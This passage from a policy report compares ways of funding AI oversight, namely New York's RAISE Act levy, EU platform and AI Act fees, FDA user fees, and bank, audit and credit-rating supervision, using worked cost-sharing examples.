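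DIGIT began hiring late. In September 2026, Governor Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). By mid-November, DIGIT had opened registration, with a deadline of January 1 (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

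For the financial year 2025-26, the governor proposed 1,441 staff and $471 million for running DFS, according to PEF's *DFS FY26 Narrative* (2025), an analysis by a public employees' union. That is about $327,000 per position including overheads, so $10.4 million would support about 32 people at DIGIT. They could read and question what developers send them, but they would be too few to staff the 48-person testing team considered earlier.

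The attorney general has set up a separate unit to enforce the state's AI laws and investigate possible harms, as StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports. Only the attorney general can seek the Act's largest fines, which are capped at the same amounts as in Illinois. The levy probably won't pay for the unit, which is outside DFS.

### Dividing a fixed bill

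"Pro rata" means in proportion, but the Act doesn't specify in proportion to what. DIGIT can settle this by making a rule, and its choice greatly affects how much each developer pays.

It makes no difference to the total. Unlike the AI Assessment Fund, which would collect a fixed percentage of capital spending, New York starts with the office's costs and divides them:

> developer's share = cost of the office × developer's base ÷ all developers' bases added together

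Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and six developers share the bill. Two are large groups that earn most of their money from advertising, and four are AI laboratories of different sizes. All the figures are invented.

| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI computing | Equal share | Share by revenue | Share by computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | $400 billion | $100 billion | $1.67 million | $5.71 million | $3.33 million |
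| Group B | $200 billion | $70 billion | $1.67 million | $2.86 million | $2.33 million |
| Laboratory C | $60 billion | $60 billion | $1.67 million | $857,000 | $2.00 million |
| Laboratory D | $30 billion | $40 billion | $1.67 million | $429,000 | $1.33 million |
| Laboratory E | $9 billion | $25 billion | $1.67 million | $129,000 | $833,000 |
| Laboratory F | $1 billion | $5 billion | $1.67 million | $14,000 | $167,000 |

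Equal shares are the easiest to calculate and the hardest to dispute. They are also fair in one sense, because registering a developer and reading its reports takes about the same work whether the developer is small or large. But under equal shares, Laboratory F pays 0.17% of its revenue, while Group A pays 0.0004%. If shares are based on revenue, Laboratory F pays almost nothing and the two groups pay 86% of the bill, mostly because of advertising revenue unrelated to frontier models. Shares based on computing fall in between, with the four laboratories paying 43%.

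How the developers split the levy would matter more if it also paid for testing. One four-month audit per developer, for models with 1 trillion active parameters, would add $19 million to $38 million, raising the total to between about $29 million and $48 million. If the developers split this equally, each would pay $4.8 million to $8.1 million, which is up to 0.8% of Laboratory F's revenue. If they split it in proportion to their computing, Laboratory F would pay $0.5 million to $0.8 million and Group A would pay $9.5 million to $16 million.

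A sensible rule would have two charges. Each developer would pay the same flat fee for registration and the reading of reports, and developers would share the cost of any testing in proportion to their spending on computing, since larger models cost more to examine. New York needs only the flat fee for now. The testing charge would require developers to report what they spend on computing.

Dividing a fixed bill also protects the office's funding when a developer leaves. If one of the six stopped training frontier models, the other five would each pay an equal share of $2 million instead of $1.67 million, and the office would lose no funding. A non-profit that lost a sixth of its donations would have to find the money elsewhere or cut its work.

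### The department that will collect the levy

DFS has been funded this way for years. In 2025 its superintendent told legislators that the companies it regulates pay for all of its work and that it gets nothing from the state's general fund (Harris, 2025, *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2026 Executive Budget*). DFS supervises more than 3,000 institutions with nearly $10 trillion in assets. Under the state's Financial Services Law, each insurer pays in proportion to its premiums in the state. The RAISE Act doesn't specify a basis for dividing the costs among companies.

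The department's record suggests that a levy can pay for specialists in a new field. By early 2025 the department had more than 60 people supervising cryptocurrency companies. After it gained authority over pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run prescription drug plans, it hired more than 25 experts for a new team. Recruiting people who can examine frontier models would be harder, because AI companies pay far more than most employers in those fields.

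But Harris also said that when she arrived in 2021 the department was "underfunded, understaffed" and had backlogs lasting years. She was describing her own improvements, so she had a reason to make the starting point look bad, but the backlogs are a specific claim. The department already relied on levies, which evidently hadn't guaranteed it enough money.

Governments can also spend the money on other purposes. Harris told legislators that the state spends some of the revenue from the department's assessments on firefighter training, newborn health screening and free vaccinations for children. A company that pays for supervision can fairly object to financing these, even if they are good causes. Under the RAISE Act, developers' payments may only cover the cost of administering the Act, which is a useful protection if DIGIT publishes its accounts.

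The largest difference is the number of companies paying. If 3,000 institutions shared the $471 million equally, each would pay about $157,000, and few could gain much by contesting the charge. With six payers, every developer can see how DIGIT calculated its share and can afford lawyers to contest it. Because payment is compulsory and the total is fixed, a dispute over shares should threaten DIGIT less than it would a voluntary fund. But if DIGIT starts sending bills and the Act doesn't define the base, a developer has an obvious argument to make in court.

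The whole levy could also disappear, because President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. DWT considers New York's law a prime target.

### Europe's fee on very large platforms

The European Union has charged technology companies for the cost of supervising them since 2023, and two of them sued over how it divided that cost among them. Article 43 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on illegal content and other risks on online services, establishes the fee. The fee applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search.

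Each year the European Commission, the EU's executive, estimates what it will spend on supervising these services. It divides the total among them according to their average number of monthly users in the EU. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide after-tax profit from the previous financial year. When a company reaches this cap, the others pay the rest. The first round of fees, in late 2023, came to about €45 million.

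This money can pay for much more than New York's levy can. It covers the cost of the Commission's supervision, which under Article 72 of the Digital Services Act can include demanding access to a platform's databases and algorithms and appointing outside experts to help examine them. Article 37 also requires every very large platform to pay directly for an independent audit each year. The Act's rules on auditors are stricter than those in Illinois. For example, an auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the previous 12 months.

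Meta and TikTok sued over the first round of fees. Meta objected that loss-making companies pay nothing, however many users they have, which leaves others to pay more. On September 10, 2025, the EU's General Court annulled both companies' fee decisions for a different reason. The Commission had set out its common method for counting users in the fee decisions themselves. The Court held that the method was an essential part of the calculation, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, a kind of general rule that the European Parliament and the member states can veto.

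The Court kept the fees in force while the Commission corrected the problem, for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, so the companies didn't get their money back immediately. The Commission called the correction purely formal and said it would adopt the method again by the proper procedure.

DIGIT can easily avoid the same mistake because it has the power to make rules. It could define the base, say where the figures come from and let developers comment before it sends the first bill. User numbers would also be a poor base for frontier AI. Users are hard to count when they reach a model through another company's product, and a model used only inside its developer's laboratory may have no outside users.

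### Why a cap on profit would exempt many AI developers

Meta's complaint about companies that make a loss is more relevant to AI than the ruling itself. The cap is simple:

> maximum fee = 0.0005 × worldwide net income in the previous year

Meta made a profit of about $23.2 billion in 2022, so its cap for the first round was about $11.6 million. Amazon lost $2.7 billion that year, so its cap was zero, although its online store is one of the largest platforms in Europe.

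Suppose a levy with this cap applied to the invented frontier AI developers above. Group A earns a profit of $130 billion, Group B earns $60 billion, and all four laboratories lose money because they spend so much on training. Group A would pay at most $65 million and Group B at most $30 million. The laboratories would pay nothing, although they account for 43% of the spending on AI computing. If the two groups stopped training frontier models, the levy would raise nothing, even though there would still be four developers to supervise.

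The cap also lowers a fast-growing company's maximum fee just as its models become more expensive to examine. When a laboratory spends another $10 billion on training a larger model, its profit falls, and so does the most it can be charged. A large investment can therefore exempt a company that could easily afford the fee.

Capping the levy is reasonable because it protects a company from a bill out of proportion to its size. A cap based on revenue would do this without exempting companies that lose money. At the same 0.05%, the four laboratories together could pay up to $50 million, and Laboratory F, the smallest, would pay no more than $500,000. A cap based on computing spending would also work.

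### Evaluations under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives the European Commission the testing power that New York lacks. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer is complying with the law, or to investigate EU-wide risks. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and demand access to the model through an interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

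But the Act doesn't let the Commission charge the developer for such an evaluation, and it has no equivalent of the Digital Services Act's annual fee. It does allow fees for advice from its panel of scientific experts, but member states pay them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed charging companies a user fee when it assesses certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. The fee would not cover evaluations of general-purpose models under Article 92.

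The Commission therefore pays for evaluations out of the EU budget. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help in assessing general-purpose models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. That is close to the American center's annual budget and would likewise buy only one to three four-month audits of the larger model. The first round of platform fees raised about five times the €9 million.

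A fee modeled on the one in the Digital Services Act could close much of this gap. The law would specify how to divide the fee among developers and cap it based on revenue. The European Parliament and the member states would have to amend the AI Act to create the fee. New York can already charge developers, but it would have to amend its law to gain the power to test their models.

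## Drug approval: sponsors pay for trials and fees pay for reviewers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can charge drug companies, examine the evidence on their products, and keep a drug off the market until the company has shown that the drug works and is reasonably safe.

A company seeking approval for a drug pays for the clinical trials and pays the FDA a user fee to review the results. The agency doesn't test drugs itself, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a guide for emergency physicians. The trials cost far more than the review, and the company has much more control over them.

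### What the trials cost

Pivotal trials supply the main evidence that a drug works, and companies rarely disclose what they spend on them. Moore, Heyward and colleagues estimated the cost of 225 such trials in *Variation in the estimated costs of pivotal clinical benefit trials*. The trials supported 101 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2015 to 2017. The estimates were based on 52 details of each trial and made with software that drug companies use to price contracts. The median trial cost $19 million, and half of the trials cost between $12 million and $33 million. Many drugs needed more than one trial, so the median cost per drug was $48 million.

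The most expensive trials cost over 100 times as much as the cheapest. A trial of four patients with a rare inherited disorder cost an estimated $2.1 million. A trial of a heart failure drug cost about $347 million, because the company had to compare the drug with an effective existing treatment and count deaths and hospital stays.

A trial's cost depends most on the number of patients, then on the number of clinic visits per patient. Together these explain about 69% of the variation in cost. Testing a drug with a small effect takes many patients, because chance could hide the effect in a small trial. Moore and colleagues' model relates the logarithm of cost to the logarithms of patients and visits, so cost follows a power law, like the one AISI found for tokens, although they call the growth exponential. The estimates exclude the costs of the drug itself, the design of the trial and the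 company's supervision of its contractors.

More recent estimates cover the whole of development. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, used trial contracts from 2000 to 2018. They put phase 3, the stage with the largest trials before approval, at an average of $89.3 million per drug. Developing one successful drug cost $172.7 million, including studies after approval. But most drugs fail, and the successful ones have to pay for the failures:

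> expected cost of a stage = cost of the stage ÷ chance that a drug entering it reaches the market

A drug that enters phase 3 has a 65.5% chance of reaching FDA review and then an 88.3% chance of approval, or about 58% overall. Sponsors therefore spend about $154 million on phase 3 trials for each approved drug. Across all stages, including failures, the total is $515.8 million per approved drug. Adding the return that investors could have earned elsewhere, at 11% a year, raises it to $879.3 million.

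Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, started from companies' published research spending and divided it by the months that patients spent in their trials. For 38 drugs approved in 2019, the median direct cost was $150 million, or $708 million including failures and the cost of capital. The mean including those items was $1.31 billion, nearly twice the median, so it overstates the cost of a typical drug. Leaving out two drugs reduced the mean by about a quarter.

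### Bias in trials that the company pays for

A company that pays for a trial of its own drug has an interest in the result. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by the medical-evidence network Cochrane, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable conclusion. If half of the independent studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

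Careless methods don't explain the gap, since the sponsored studies were about as good as the others at assigning patients at random and following them up, and better at blinding (hiding who is getting the drug). The reviewers concluded that industry sponsorship causes a bias that standard quality checks can't detect. According to *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, a summary for family doctors of an earlier version of the review, bias may remain in the study's design, the choice of patients and the analysis. For example, a company can compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival's.

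Part of the gap may arise because companies test more promising drugs. A company has good reason to run an expensive trial only when it expects the drug to succeed, while a public funder may test a treatment because doctors doubt it. The comparisons can't separate this effect from bias. Cochrane also rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. But conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies, which is hard to explain by companies choosing better drugs.

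Three safeguards limit what a sponsor can do. Sponsors have to register most trials publicly, which makes it harder to hide a failed trial or quietly change what it was supposed to measure. They also write a protocol that specifies in advance which patients to enroll, what outcome to measure and how to analyze the data, and they can agree on it with the FDA before the trial starts. Finally, FDA inspectors visit clinics and compare patients' records with the data the sponsor submitted.

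These safeguards haven't removed the difference. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. The results favored the sponsor's product in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably higher than for trials in general, because doctors tend to cite successes. The full protocol was available for 359 of the trials, but only 5 made their data available outright. Outsiders can therefore more easily check whether a company followed its plan than whether it analyzed the data correctly.

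### How the FDA sets its fees

Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) in 1992, when drug applications faced long backlogs (American Action Forum, *Primer Prescription Drug User Fee Agreement*). Companies would pay fees, and in return the FDA would act on 90% of applications within 12 months or face funding cuts (Harvard Gazette, 2008). A 1997 law shortened the target to 10 months for most drugs.

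Congress has to renew the Act every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate a letter that sets out what the agency will do and what resources it needs. The law then turns a yearly revenue target into two fees:

> application fee = 20% of the target ÷ expected number of full applications
>
> program fee = 80% of the target ÷ number of products that owe the fee

For fiscal 2027, the base revenue is about $1.515 billion before adjustments for inflation and other factors, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. A fifth of that would come from fees on the equivalent of about 66 full applications.

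| Fee | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Application with clinical data | $4,682,003 | $4,600,753 |
| Application without clinical data | $2,341,002 | $2,300,376 |
| Program fee, per product per year | $442,213 | $416,857 |

Under FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*, each strength of a drug counts as a separate product, but a company pays at most five program fees a year for one approved application, or about $2.1 million at the 2027 rate. The application and program fees both fell in 2027, although the base revenue rose by almost 6%. Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027* (2026) suggests staff cuts or a recovery in the number of applications as possible reasons. The agency uses a ten-year average of fee-paying applications, so one unusual year changes the application fee only a little.

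This design gives the FDA little financial reason to approve a particular drug. The company pays when it applies and gets no refund if the agency rejects the drug. A company that paid the first time can resubmit a rejected application for free. Once a drug is approved, the company starts to owe program fees, but these mainly reduce what other companies pay, because the agency has already set the year's total.

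A small business can ask the FDA to waive the fee for its first application. The agency can also waive fees to protect public health or where they would be a significant barrier to innovation, and drugs for rare diseases are usually exempt from the application fee. Even so, Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, wanted lower fees in the next agreement to help small companies and individual inventors (Eglovitch, 2025, *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees as reauthorization process begins*). A company that receives a waiver must still run trials. An AI law could likewise waive fees for small laboratories but still require evaluations, since their models may be as dangerous as those of large ones.

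### Who decides what the money is for

In 2008, fees covered about half of the $680 million that the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The 2027 fee base is about 4.5 times what fees raised in 2008, so fees have grown much faster than inflation. The FDA can adjust the fees every year and renegotiate the total every five years.

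But fee income didn't protect the FDA's staff, because a supervisor that relies on fees still needs the government's permission to employ people. In April 2025 the government cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, affecting more than one in six employees, according to the medical review *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*, which warns that drug reviews and safety alerts could slow down.

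The negotiations also give the industry a say in how the FDA works. At a meeting in January 2026, five FDA officials and six industry representatives, including employees of Johnson & Johnson and Amgen, discussed safety monitoring after approval. They agreed on the text and, in principle, on the resources, according to FDA minutes (2026). Companies thus helped decide how much the agency would spend looking for harm from their own products. The trade group BIO (2026) calls itself "a lead industry negotiator" of the agreement.

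Consumer groups had less influence. FDA officials consulted them in separate meetings and, in April, gave them an overview of the proposed agreement. Some raised concerns about transparency and independent researchers' access to data (FDA, 2026). A month later, the agency told patient and consumer groups that the negotiations with industry were over (FDA, 2026). The public could still comment on the draft until October 16, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026).

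Congress makes the final decision, but it has a deadline too, because the FDA's power to collect the fees expires in September 2027, as FDA's *PDUFA VIII* explains. The agency would lose a large part of its budget if Congress let that power lapse, so its negotiators have a strong reason to reach a deal that the industry will support.

If six developers paid for an AI supervisor and negotiated its work program every five years, each would have far more influence over it than a typical drug company has over its regulator. To limit that influence, a legislature could make the fee permanent by law and let developers comment on the supervisor's plans but not negotiate them. It could also use taxes to fund the work developers like least, such as looking for harm after release.

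### Faster reviews and the argument about deadlines

The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. This brought useful drugs to patients sooner and let companies start selling them sooner. Fees probably explain much of the change because they paid for more reviewers, but the FDA also used faster routes to approval more often. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that the average number of approvals with priority review more than doubled after 1992.

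In 2008 Daniel Carpenter of Harvard, with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, published evidence that the deadlines harmed drug safety. Approval was 3.4 times as likely in the two months before a deadline as at other times, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. Severe safety problems later led 14% of the drugs approved just before a deadline to leave the market or receive the FDA's strongest warning, compared with 3% of other drugs.

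The FDA said it couldn't reproduce the numbers. Its own data showed somewhat more withdrawals among the drugs approved just before a deadline, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Its drug chief, Janet Woodcock, said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready. Another official, Douglas Throckmorton, pointed out that most new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

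Carpenter admitted to leaving out four or five warnings but said the FDA had missed many as well. In the revised figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had problems (about 13 drugs), compared with 5% of the 226 others (about 11). If the first group had three fewer drugs with problems and the second had three more, the difference would no longer be statistically significant in a simple test, so the result could depend on a handful of disputed warnings.

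A difficult drug might take reviewers until the deadline and cause more problems later, even if nobody rushed. The study partly addresses this objection by also comparing drugs approved just before the deadline with those approved in the months after it, which had fewer problems even though they were presumably difficult too.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found the same pattern over a longer period and for more kinds of safety problem. They suggest that the damage happens in the last stage of a review, when officials write a drug's warnings and plan how to manage its risks. An agency is certain to be penalized immediately for missing a deadline, while the harm from a poor decision may take years to appear.

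In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious differences between drugs. After they corrected both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also written the agency's reply to the first study, so both sides were defending earlier positions. A 2026 review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, still describes the link as only potential.

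There is good evidence that decisions bunch before deadlines but only weak evidence that this harms patients. Neither finding shows that industry money by itself makes reviewers lenient, because the fees and the deadlines began together. The 2008 study recommended relying more on extra staff and less on deadlines, according to Psychiatric Times. That would keep the staff who made reviews faster while reducing the pressure to finish by a particular day.

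Developers who pay fees for AI evaluations will probably ask for deadlines too. An evaluator could agree to a target for most cases but keep the right to extend it without financial penalty if it finds something alarming.

### What carries over to AI

The drug system depends on the product staying the same. A company can sell the same molecule for decades, so it can spread the cost of a $48 million set of trials over many years of sales. A frontier model may have a successor before the FDA's standard ten-month review target would have passed. PDUFA doesn't charge an application fee for a supplement, the filing a company makes to change an approved drug. An AI law that copied this rule would raise no application fees from updates, although updates would account for much of the work. An annual fee would suit AI better, with evaluators deciding which changes are large enough to need new tests.

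A drug company also can't legally sell a drug without FDA approval, so it runs expensive trials and hands over its data. This gives the FDA access that METR has only by invitation. New York's law doesn't require developers to show that their models are safe. If developers paid a review fee but didn't need approval, they could ignore an unfavorable review and would have less reason to supply good evidence.

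However, a gate could do a lot of harm if officials set it badly. Drug reviewers can usually compare a drug's benefits and risks for patients with a particular disease, but a general-purpose model has millions of uses, and delaying it would delay all of them. A narrower gate might cover only a few catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons.

The third difference is that a drug trial has an agreed end point, such as the number of deaths within a year, so statisticians can calculate how many patients the trial needs to detect an effect of a given size. AI evaluators have not agreed on an end point, and nobody knows exactly how a model's success in a simulated network translates into harm outside it.

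Drug regulators have a milder version of this problem. Many trials measure a surrogate, such as a blood test result that doctors expect to predict the patient's health. These trials cost an average of $24 million in 2015 and 2016, compared with $65 million for trials that measured clinical outcomes such as death. Most tests of dangerous AI abilities are surrogates too, because evaluators can't test a model by letting it attack a real hospital.

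Registration would be the easiest part of the drug system to copy. Before testing a model, a developer could give a regulator its planned tests, the token limit, the number of attempts and the result that would count as dangerous. It would then have to report every result. This would cost very little and make it harder to publish only the reassuring tests. The regulator should also be able to object to the plan, since Cochrane's findings suggest a sponsor can influence results in ways that ordinary quality checks miss.

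### Testing as a share of development cost

An AI audit costs about the same percentage of a training run's cost as FDA review does of a drug's development cost. At the chip speed and the $2.95 hourly price used earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million GPU-hours and costs about $205 million. A model with 1 trillion active parameters would use that many operations to train on about 17 trillion tokens. The table compares such a run with the average drug in the study by Sertkaya and colleagues, using the drug's cost before adjustment for failures and the cost of capital.

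| Item | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FDA review | $2.6 million | 1.5% of the drug's development |
| Phase 3 trials | $89.3 million | 52% of the drug's development |
| Four-month audit, training run of 10^26 operations | $3.1–6.4 million | 1.5–3.1% of training |
| The same audit, training run of 10^27 operations | $3.1–6.4 million | 0.15–0.3% of training |

The drug figures are in 2018 dollars. The current application fee of $4.6 million would be 2.7% of the same development cost, or about 2% after adjusting for inflation. The AI percentages would be lower as shares of total development cost, because training cost leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments.

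Drug trials take a much larger share than review fees. If a developer spent as much on outside testing, relative to its other costs, as a drug company spends on phase 3, its testing bill for the smaller training run would be about $220 million. That would buy 34 to 71 of these audits, far more than the available specialists could carry out for every new model. The comparison also overstates what AI testing should cost, because phase 3 trials test both whether a drug works and whether it is safe, while AI developers learn much of what they need to know about usefulness from their customers. But one deep audit is no larger a burden on a frontier developer than a review fee is on a typical drug company, which also has to pay for trials.

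## Financial supervision: levies, audit fees and credit ratings

Finance uses several of these funding arrangements side by side. Banks pay levies to their supervisors, listed companies hire their own auditors, and borrowers pay the agencies that rate their bonds. Finance has had very large failures, so it provides more evidence than AI does about how payment affects an examiner's judgment.

### Dividing the cost of supervising banks

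The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the euro area's largest banks and oversees the national authorities that supervise the smaller ones. Its fees for 2025 were €690.0 million, of which the largest banks paid €659.1 million, according to the ECB's *Total annual fees*. The ECB bills banks each spring for what it spent the previous year, so the fees rise with its costs. The 2025 total was €9.5 million higher than the 2024 total because of an EU-wide stress test, new responsibilities for banks' digital resilience and investment in computer systems.

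The ECB's *How is the annual supervisory fee calculated?* explains how the banks share the bill. The large banks pay a tenth of their total in equal parts, except that those with assets of €10 billion or less pay half a part. They pay the rest in proportion to their assets and their risk exposure, which counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. The two measures have equal weight:

> variable fee = variable total × (share of assets + share of risk exposure) ÷ 2

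The table applies this to an invented bank with €1.5 trillion of assets and €400 billion of risk exposure. It uses the €677.0 million that the ECB expects to spend on supervising large banks in 2026 and the latest data on the 113 banks that pay.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal part | 10% of €677.0 million ÷ 113 | €0.6 million |
| Share of assets | €1,500 billion ÷ €24,939 billion | 6.01% |
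| Share of risk exposure | €400 billion ÷ €7,900 billion | 5.06% |
| Variable part | 5.54% of the remaining €612.0 million | €33.9 million |
| Total fee | | €34.5 million |

The bank pays about 2.3 cents for every €1,000 of its assets. If its risk exposure were €600 billion, it would pay almost €8 million more, so banks that take more risk pay more of the cost of supervising them. If computing were the only measure of size, the ECB's formula would charge the smallest of the six invented developers in the New York example about $317,000 of a $10 million bill and the largest about $3.2 million.

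The number of smaller banks and groups that pay has fallen 40% since 2014, to 1,904, but the ECB still recovers its costs from those that remain. Its rules on late payment are clearer than New York's. According to the ECB's *Frequently asked questions*, a bank that misses the 35-day deadline owes interest at the ECB's main lending rate plus 8 percentage points. A bank can appeal to a review board within a month and can also go to court.

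For 2026/27, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2026) grouped firms by line of business and divided costs of £788.9 million among the groups. It then divides each group's share among its firms by a measure that suits the business, such as deposits, mortgages, income or the number of traders. Banks that take deposits pay in bands, and the rate in the top band is 65% higher than in the lowest. A hypothetical bank with £300 billion of eligible liabilities (broadly, its customers' deposits) would owe about £7.9 million. Having 500,000 mortgages would add roughly £1.9 million, and having 300 traders would add roughly £2.7 million.

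The FCA used £72.4 million of penalties kept from the previous year to lower firms' fees, which cut the charge on deposits by 11.7%. Fines therefore don't increase the FCA's budget, so it has no financial reason to look for offenses. Banks pay a separate levy for the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which checks that they are financially sound. Wiles reports in *PRA sets fees and levies for 2026/27* that the PRA needs £345.3 million for the year.

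### Enron and its auditor

Listed companies choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. Enron was hiding debts in partnerships that it left out of its accounts, and it went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and nearly all its employees.

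The $52 million Enron paid Andersen was about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, far below the usual 10% or 15% limit on income from one client. Such limits are based on the whole firm's income, but a client may matter much more to the local office and to the partner in charge, whose career can depend on keeping it. An AI evaluator with many clients could have the same problem in a team that works with a single developer.

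Before Enron's collapse, American accounting firms reviewed one another's work, and Deloitte gave Andersen a favorable review around the time Enron failed. A Public Oversight Board oversaw these reviews, but the profession funded the board. In 2000 the accountants' professional body refused to pay for the board's planned special reviews of whether firms were following the independence rules.

After another huge accounting fraud, at the telephone company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. Companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors must hire them. The Act bans auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and requires them to replace the lead partner after five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline auditors.

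Financial audits cost more than most AI evaluations. S&P 500 companies pay very roughly $10 million a year on average for their audits, and the largest banks pay several times as much. Even the four-month audit of the larger model, estimated earlier at up to $6.4 million, would cost less than that average.

### Who pays the oversight board

The PCAOB gets most of its money from a levy on listed companies and securities brokers. The accounting firms that it inspects don't pay this levy. According to the PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee*, a company generally pays if its average market value was above $75 million in the previous year, and an investment fund pays if its value was above $500 million. The PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the formula for companies:

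> company's fee = total for all companies × its average market value ÷ combined market value of all companies that pay

Investment funds count at only 10% of their value. Companies owed a total of $280.3 million for 2026, so a company that made up 1% of the combined value would pay about $2.8 million. Thousands of companies share the bill, so the board does not depend on any one of them for funding.

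### Whether inspections improved audits

The board inspects the largest accounting firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the audit team. They publish the serious faults they find in those audits. They keep criticism of the firm's general quality controls secret for a year, and permanently if the firm fixes the problems in that time.

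The board found serious faults in 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026) reports better results at the six largest firms as well. These figures are weak evidence of improvement, because the board picks many of the audits for their risk and the rate also depends on how strict the inspectors are.

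A comparison of foreign auditors is more convincing. Some foreign governments refused to let the board inspect auditors whose clients had shares listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared these auditors with foreign auditors that the board could inspect. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The two groups hadn't differed before inspections began. Countries that refused inspections may have changed in other ways, and none of these measures counts errors in audits. But the study suggests that the possibility of an inspection makes auditors more careful, even when the client still pays them.

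Inspections work less well if the auditor knows which audits will be inspected. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors were about to examine. Its staff then went back over the files. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The incident shows how hard it is to keep inspectors separate from the firms they inspect when those firms are also their most likely future employers.

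### When borrowers began to pay for ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors originally paid for the ratings by subscribing to the agencies' publications. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. A common explanation is that photocopiers let investors share ratings without paying. The same free-riding makes AI test results hard to sell.

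*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave to the same bonds before and after S&P began charging issuers. When Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors, S&P's ratings were lower on average. After S&P started charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or that had lower credit quality, where the incentive to please the issuer was strongest.

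Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, so a general change in the economy can't easily explain the result. Issuers might have started to give S&P better information once they became customers, but it isn't clear why that would have helped mainly the bonds with high fees. The study shows that S&P's ratings of the same kind of bond changed after issuers started paying for them. It doesn't show that the new ratings were wrong, since S&P might have been too strict before.

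The conflict became much worse with the mortgage securities that failed in 2008. A handful of banks assembled most of these securities, and each bank brought the agencies regular business. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the one with the most favorable view.

In May 2010 the US Senate voted for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have ended this choice. A new board would have assigned an agency to give each complex security its first rating, at random or by a method that considered past accuracy. The agencies opposed the plan. In the final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea first. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion the next year, but it never set up the system.

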